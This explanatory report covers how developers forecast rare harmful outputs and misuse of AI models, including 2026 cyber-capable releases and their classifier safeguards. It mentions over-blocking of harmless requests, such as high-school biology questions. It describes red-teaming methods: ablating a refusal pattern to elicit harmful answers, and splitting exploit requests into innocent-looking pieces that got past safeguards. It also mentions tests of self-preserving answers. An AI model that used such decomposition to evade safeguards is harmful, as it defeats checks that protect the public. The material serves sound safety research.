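For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries about each, all intended to draw out a piece of dangerous information. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, a set 10 to 900 times as large. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

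The baseline, the log-normal method, fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. The researchers also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level and the chance that at least one query produces the target answer. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

| Quantity forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, log-normal baseline |
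|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | about 50× | about 240× |
| Share of queries above a chosen level | about 6× | about 4,500× |
| Chance of at least one target answer | about 20× | about 330× |

The new method clearly beat the baseline, but its average error of 50× is large. Its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Given the average error, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even errors this large came to less than 0.02 in absolute terms. When the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

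The direction of the errors matters too, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The new method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

These experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, or of a keyword within it, because a computer can calculate that without generating thousands of answers. But an answer can contain the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each query and checked whether they contained the keyword. Forecasts of the highest probability were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 for assuming that no later query would be riskier than the riskiest test query. When every test query had a chance below 50% of producing the keyword but a later query exceeded 50%, the method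 predicted this 75% of the time. The later sets had at most 10,000 queries, so the method didn't have to extrapolate as far as in the larger experiments.

The researchers also tested whether some instructions to Claude would make it choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error in the forecast of the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was much smaller on questions where no test instruction had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The errors on those questions were 0.14 and 0.18, respectively.

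None of the experiments extrapolated beyond about three orders of magnitude, since checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean running a billion queries. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend that far with "only slightly more extrapolation" on the graph. In the worked example, extending the line gives the riskiest of a billion queries a 29% chance of a harmful answer, but a billion queries is a million times the size of the test, and no experiment has tested whether the line stays straight that far.

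Every query in the main experiments sought dangerous information, so $n$ is the number of attempts to get such information, not the number of messages a service receives. If one message in 100,000 is an attempt, a billion messages contain 10,000 attempts. As with adversarial testing, the developer has to forecast the number of attempts separately.

### Making a model fail more often

Jones and colleagues mostly used fixed sentences because generating thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the compute needed by using importance sampling, an old technique for estimating rare events. It draws samples from a setting where the event is common, then gives each sample less weight to correct for how much rarer the event really is.

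The researchers first showed that testing a model's answer to each request only once can miss harmful behavior. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once with its most likely words. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

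To make harmful answers more common, the researchers found a pattern in each model's internal activity that is associated with refusing, and partly removed it. The altered model answers harmful requests much more readily. A judge model labels its answers as harmful or not, and each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $x$, $q(x)$ is the probability that the altered one does, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

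$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model gives it once in ten. In 500 tries, the altered model produces it about 50 times, and each occurrence gets a weight of 0.001. The weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of 0.0001. The original model would have about a 95% chance of never producing the answer in 500 tries.

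If the model is altered so much that it writes answers the original almost never would, most samples get negligible weights and the estimate depends on the few with large weights. Angell and colleagues therefore blended the two models or switched to the original after the first few words, and used a tenth of the requests to choose the best settings. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

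That comparison can only check probabilities large enough to measure with 10,000 samples. For one request, the method estimated that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully five times in a trillion, which would take hundreds of billions of samples to check directly. An estimate this low could also mean that the altered model rarely produces the kinds of harmful answer the original would give.

The method requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to Claude or ChatGPT. Schwarzer and Niekum also object that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. This matters little for a model that only writes text in a laboratory, but it could matter for an agent that can act on other computers.

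### The test on paraphrased queries

Angell and colleagues then asked whether estimates for some queries could predict the risk from others. They had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, for a total of 7,725 queries. Small changes in wording had large effects. Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance of answering one of its paraphrases.

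The researchers put a random 30% of the paraphrases in a test set and treated the other 70% as future use. If $F(\tau)$ is the fraction of test queries whose risk is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ future queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

Forecasts from this formula closely matched the results in the larger set.

This was an easy test. With a random split, an average of seven or eight of each request's 25 paraphrases would have been in the test set, so the "unseen" queries were mostly new wordings of requests the researchers had already measured. The test would have been harder if they had kept all the paraphrases of a request on the same side of the split. The future set was also only 2.3 times as large as the test set. Unlike Jones and colleagues, the researchers used the observed distribution without extending its tail, so their formula gives zero probability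 to any risk higher than the highest in the test set.

### When a new group of users arrives

Both forecasting methods assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. A small change in who uses the model can break that assumption. In the earlier example, the forecast from a test of 1,000 queries was that the riskiest of 100,000 queries would have a 2% chance of producing a harmful answer. According to the fitted line, a query with a 20% chance should occur only about once in 100 million queries.

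Now suppose a new feature attracts a group who send 0.1% of all queries, and each of their queries has a 20% chance of getting a harmful answer. Of 100,000 queries, 100 come from this group and produce about 20 harmful answers. The highest risk is ten times the forecast, and queries that risky are about 100,000 times as common as the line predicted. The forecast may still be accurate for the other 99.9% of traffic.

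A larger test would help only if the group were already using the model. In that case, a random sample of 1,000 queries would miss the group 37% of the time, while one of 10,000 would almost certainly include some of its queries. If the group arrives after release, no sample of earlier traffic will contain it.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast can fail even when the users don't change. They took prompts that WildChat marks as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The test prompts and the later ones came from the same collection, yet the method of Jones and colleagues gave forecasts that were too low for all 11 models. In one of the worse cases, 250 test prompts led to a forecast about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050. Schwarzer and Niekum explain that a rare kind of prompt can appear in a large set but be missing from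 a small one, so the line describes only the other prompts.

One remedy is to train the model so that its riskiest scores fall closer to a straight line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But the training uses a large set of inputs to stand in for later use, so it can't draw on kinds of requests that nobody thought to include.

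Jones and colleagues didn't study changes in the distribution of queries. They hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, but note that attackers may adapt to a model and that new abilities may lead people to use it in new settings. Williams and colleagues suggest that OpenAI could sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for the bias, but warn that this wouldn't be enough if a new ability creates failures that old conversations don't trigger.

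In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate artificial prompts from random numbers and search in stages for those that make a model write excessively long or repetitive answers. If one prompt in ten passes the first stage, and one in ten of those passes the second, the chance of passing both is one in 100. Multiplying the rates across several stages gives the probability of a very rare result from as few as 200 queries, without access to the model's weights. But the result depends on the set of artificial prompts, and the researchers describe their probabilities as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The probabilities are useful for comparing two models on the same prompts.

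Jones and colleagues also propose continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as real queries arrive. In the example with the new group, about ten of the first 10,000 queries would come from its members. Those would probably be the ten riskiest, and the forecast would rise sharply. By then the model would already have given the group about two harmful answers.

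## Cyber-capable models in 2026: forecasting use without past traffic

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that were much better than their predecessors at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The companies couldn't tell from old conversations how many attackers these abilities would attract, because people who had no use for the weaker models would not appear in their logs.

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the assessment of malicious use into three stages. The first is plausibility, or whether a model can do a harmful task at all, which testers can establish by getting it to succeed once. The second is performance, or how well, reliably and cheaply the model does the task compared with other tools. The third is observed use, which covers what people do with the model, who they are and how often they do it.

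A developer can study plausibility and performance before release, but has to guess at observed use. Goldstein and Sastry expect actual use to differ from these guesses, partly because analysts tend to assume that adversaries will do what the analysts would do. In the 1980s, for example, US government analysts feared that public source code for encryption would help the Soviets break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities.

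### How the companies released the models

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations for defensive security work. This limited the number of users at first, whereas GPT-2's staged release had begun with smaller models. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists companies such as Apple and Microsoft among the organisations, along with groups that maintain critical software. By June, these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

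On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that the two are the same underlying model, but that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5 when classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), an Anthropic executive attributes the timing of the release to the company's confidence in these safeguards. Anthropic expected attackers to try to get around them, but didn't estimate in its announcement how many would try, and called even overall demand for Fable 5 "difficult to predict".

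Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless programming requests more often.

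OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The company says the model's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on its previous models. Users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model, and OpenAI limits the most sensitive abilities to trusted defenders.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI trained it to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. The overview doesn't estimate how many users that would affect.

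### What a count of blocked requests measures

On launch day, Anthropic reported that the classifiers had triggered in less than 5% of Fable 5 sessions in early data. This figure covers biology, chemistry and copying as well as hacking, and includes harmless requests. If one session in 10,000 were malicious and the classifiers flagged 5% of sessions, at most one flagged session in 500 would be malicious.

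Anthropic knew it would block harmless requests. It sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably benign, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers did at its return in July |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Aimed to block all of it |
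| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network to test its security | Aimed to block it |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Blocked a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging | Aimed to allow it, with some mistakes |

The count of blocked requests could therefore include requests from both a contracted security consultant and a ransomware gang. It would exclude those from a scammer who used no malware, because these classifiers do not cover fraud.

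The number of blocked requests can also differ from the number of people who asked for something dangerous. For a later model, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that a file or search result can trigger a switch to another model even if the user typed nothing suspicious. Anthropic says its apps automatically pass a flagged Fable 5 request to the weaker model, while its service for software developers blocks the request unless the developer has chosen otherwise. If a developer's program tried a blocked request five times, one task could produce five blocks.

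A change in the threshold can change the number of blocks far more than a change in demand can. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. Suppose 10 of 100,000 sessions are malicious, and the old classifier flags 2,000 sessions and the new one 300, each including all 10. Blocks fall by 85%, although just as many people are seeking help with a weapon. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could also see roughly 60% fewer cyber blocks per session after a September update.

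OpenAI's tenfold increase is equally hard to interpret as a sign of demand. If OpenAI compared the old and new safeguards on the same activity, the old ones must have missed at least 90% of what it now counts as potentially harmful. If it compared different periods, some of the increase could come from more people trying to misuse the model. The ratio also doesn't show what share of all requests OpenAI blocks, or how many of the blocked users were attackers.

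### Wrongly blocked users

Outside tests give some idea of how often Fable 5's safeguards stopped harmless work. In seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous tester reports asking the model 120 multiple-choice exam questions. The safeguards blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. They blocked none of the 15 on computer security, but with so few questions, that result is compatible with a true block rate of up to 18%. Exam questions are also a poor substitute for security engineers' programming work.

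*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports Fable 5's results on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall rate is a simple weighted average, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, at least three times the share of sessions diverted in Anthropic's early data. The share of work that a safeguard interrupts therefore depends heavily on what people are doing.

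Anthropic measured the problem more directly before it released Fable 5.1 in September. It sampled cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than the classifiers on two other Anthropic models.

As with replayed conversations, this should work better for harmless users, who will probably bring the same tasks to Fable 5.1, than for attackers drawn by its new abilities. The language model can also misclassify attackers who hide their aims. A testing company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to get exploits for known vulnerabilities out of Fable 5.1. In 10 sessions, its testers broke the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and Fable 5.1 helped with them. Four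 of these sessions led to a working exploit, but only after a weaker model had supplied critical steps. A grader given only Fable 5.1's part might well have labelled those sessions defensive. Anthropic now keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests.

Anthropic published one numerical forecast of blocked traffic, though it wasn't about hacking. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's estimate that a safeguard against helping rival AI developers would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Under the original plan, Fable 5 would have given these users worse help without telling them. Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, so the forecast was never properly tested under those conditions. It was still better than a general warning about misuse,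 because it gave a rate and a denominator that someone could check.

### What vetted users can teach

Restricted access is a good way to study a model's performance. The first Glasswing partners found an average of about 200 serious flaws each within two months, which is much stronger evidence of the model's usefulness than a laboratory test. This result is also a rough guide to what skilled attackers might achieve, although most would lack the partners' access to private source code. A developer can also learn from the partners' requests what legitimate security work looks like, which should help it train classifiers to allow that work.

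But vetted users can't show how often the public will try to misuse a model. Anthropic chose its partners because they defend important software, much as OpenAI chose trusted people for DALL·E 2's preview. Even if Anthropic had chosen its partners at random, there would be too few of them. If one organisation in 10,000 would misuse the model, a random sample of 200 would have only a 2% chance of including at least one.

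Vetted users may also be a poor sample of legitimate users. Large companies scan their own code and have security teams to interpret the results, while a student may be practising on a deliberately vulnerable website. A classifier that has learned to recognise the companies' work as legitimate could still block the student's. Vetting an organisation also doesn't vet everyone who uses its account, as the hacker who used Claude through stolen keys showed.

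A developer could learn more by adding a random sample of ordinary customers to the trial and monitoring them closely. If one customer in 10,000 would misuse the model, a sample of 10,000 would have a 63% chance of including at least one such customer. But that person might behave well while the company was watching, and a sample of existing customers would still leave out anyone who would sign up only for the new ability.

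### Modelling the attackers

Developers can instead estimate how many people might attack and what they could achieve. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second draft of voluntary guidelines published by the standards agency NIST, recommends that developers start before they train a model. They would first collect evidence from "proxy models", which are similar models already in use, including evidence of how often people misuse them. They would then write threat profiles that describe who might misuse the new model, the chain of tasks needed to cause harm, which of those tasks the model would help with, and the resulting harm.

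The draft tells developers to estimate the likelihood and impact of the harm for each profile, considering the number of malicious actors, their motivation and capacity, and the other tools they could use. It also suggests that developers document how their past predictions compared with the actual impact of proxy models. Neither Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 nor OpenAI's overview of Astra includes such a comparison for hacking.

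A simple model of this kind needs four inputs. Let $N$ be the number of people who try to misuse the model, $h$ the hours each spends trying to get past its safeguards, $\lambda$ the average number of successes per hour of trying, and $D$ the added harm when someone succeeds. Then

$$\text{expected added harm} = N\,(1-e^{-\lambda h})\,D.$$

The term in brackets is the chance that a person succeeds at least once in $h$ hours.

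Tests before release provide evidence about $\lambda$. Outside testers in Anthropic's bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. By the $3/n$ rule for events that never occurred in testing, this result is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, if real attackers are about as skilled as the testers. The true rate may not be far below that limit, since the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

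$D$ should include only harm that the attacker couldn't have caused with other tools. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration that Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5. The researchers had got past a safeguard, but that demonstration would have added almost no harm.

Suppose a developer's experts are 90% confident in each of the ranges below. The ranges are invented for illustration, except for the upper limit on successes per hour. The final column shows how wide the range for total harm would still be if the developer learned that row's input exactly.

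| Input | Range | Highest divided by lowest | Remaining range for total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who try | 100 to 10,000 | 100× | 3,100× |
| Hours each spends | 10 to 100 | 10× | 7,900× |
| Successes per hour | 0.0001 to 0.003 | 30× | 5,500× |
| Added harm per success | $10,000 to $10 million | 1,000× | 480× |

The central estimate is about 17 successes and $5.4 million of added harm. We combine the ranges by assuming that the inputs are independent and that their logarithms follow bell curves, so the squares of the ranges' widths on a logarithmic scale add. The 90% range for total harm runs from about $50,000 to $560 million, a factor of roughly 10,500.

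Harm per success contributes the most uncertainty, followed by the number of people who try. Even if testing established the success rate exactly, the top of the forecast range would still be 5,500 times the bottom. Knowing the harm per success would reduce that ratio to 480. With different input ranges, another input could contribute the most, so a developer should do this calculation before deciding where to spend its research budget.

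The inputs also affect one another. A model that makes attacks more profitable will probably attract more attackers, which makes the true range wider than the calculated one. Stronger safeguards lower the success rate and may also deter some people from trying.

### Worst-case capability or expected use

One response to a 10,000-fold range is to stop forecasting use and set limits according to the worst thing the model could do. Anthropic took roughly this approach to biology when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. The calculation above gives this approach some support, because a company that planned only for the central estimate would be badly underprepared. The harm averaged over all the possibilities is about 50 times that estimate, since the rare worst outcomes contribute so much.

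The argument against such limits is that they are certain to burden many people, while the harm they are meant to prevent is uncertain and would come from a few. One company founder told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. The limits could also weaken cyber defences. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that the same tools can help defenders and attackers. OpenAI makes a similar argument for broad access, citing its tests, which suggest that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks.

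Even a worst-case policy depends on an implicit forecast. Let $m$ be the malicious share of some type of request, $D$ the expected added harm from answering a malicious one, and $c$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking them all is worthwhile if

$$mD > (1-m)\,c.$$

If answering a malicious request does $50,000 of expected harm and blocking a harmless one costs $5, a developer should block this type of request if more than about one in 10,000 is malicious. Knowing the worst that the model can do helps to estimate the harm from answering a malicious request ($D$), but not the share of requests that are malicious ($m$). For bioweapons, $D$ may be so large that almost any plausible $m$ justifies blocking. For scanning a public website, whether to block depends much more on who is asking.

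The case for starting with strict safeguards is therefore strongest when the possible harm is extreme and the developer has no relevant traffic. It weakens as evidence arrives, and Anthropic loosened its biology and cyber safeguards within three months of launching Fable 5. That evidence is more useful for reducing unnecessary blocks than for estimating the number of attackers, since successful attackers try to look like ordinary users.

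A developer has more reason to plan for the worst case before release if it can't withdraw or monitor the model afterward. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within days and later adjust its classifiers because the model ran on computers that it or its partners controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies or count the requests.
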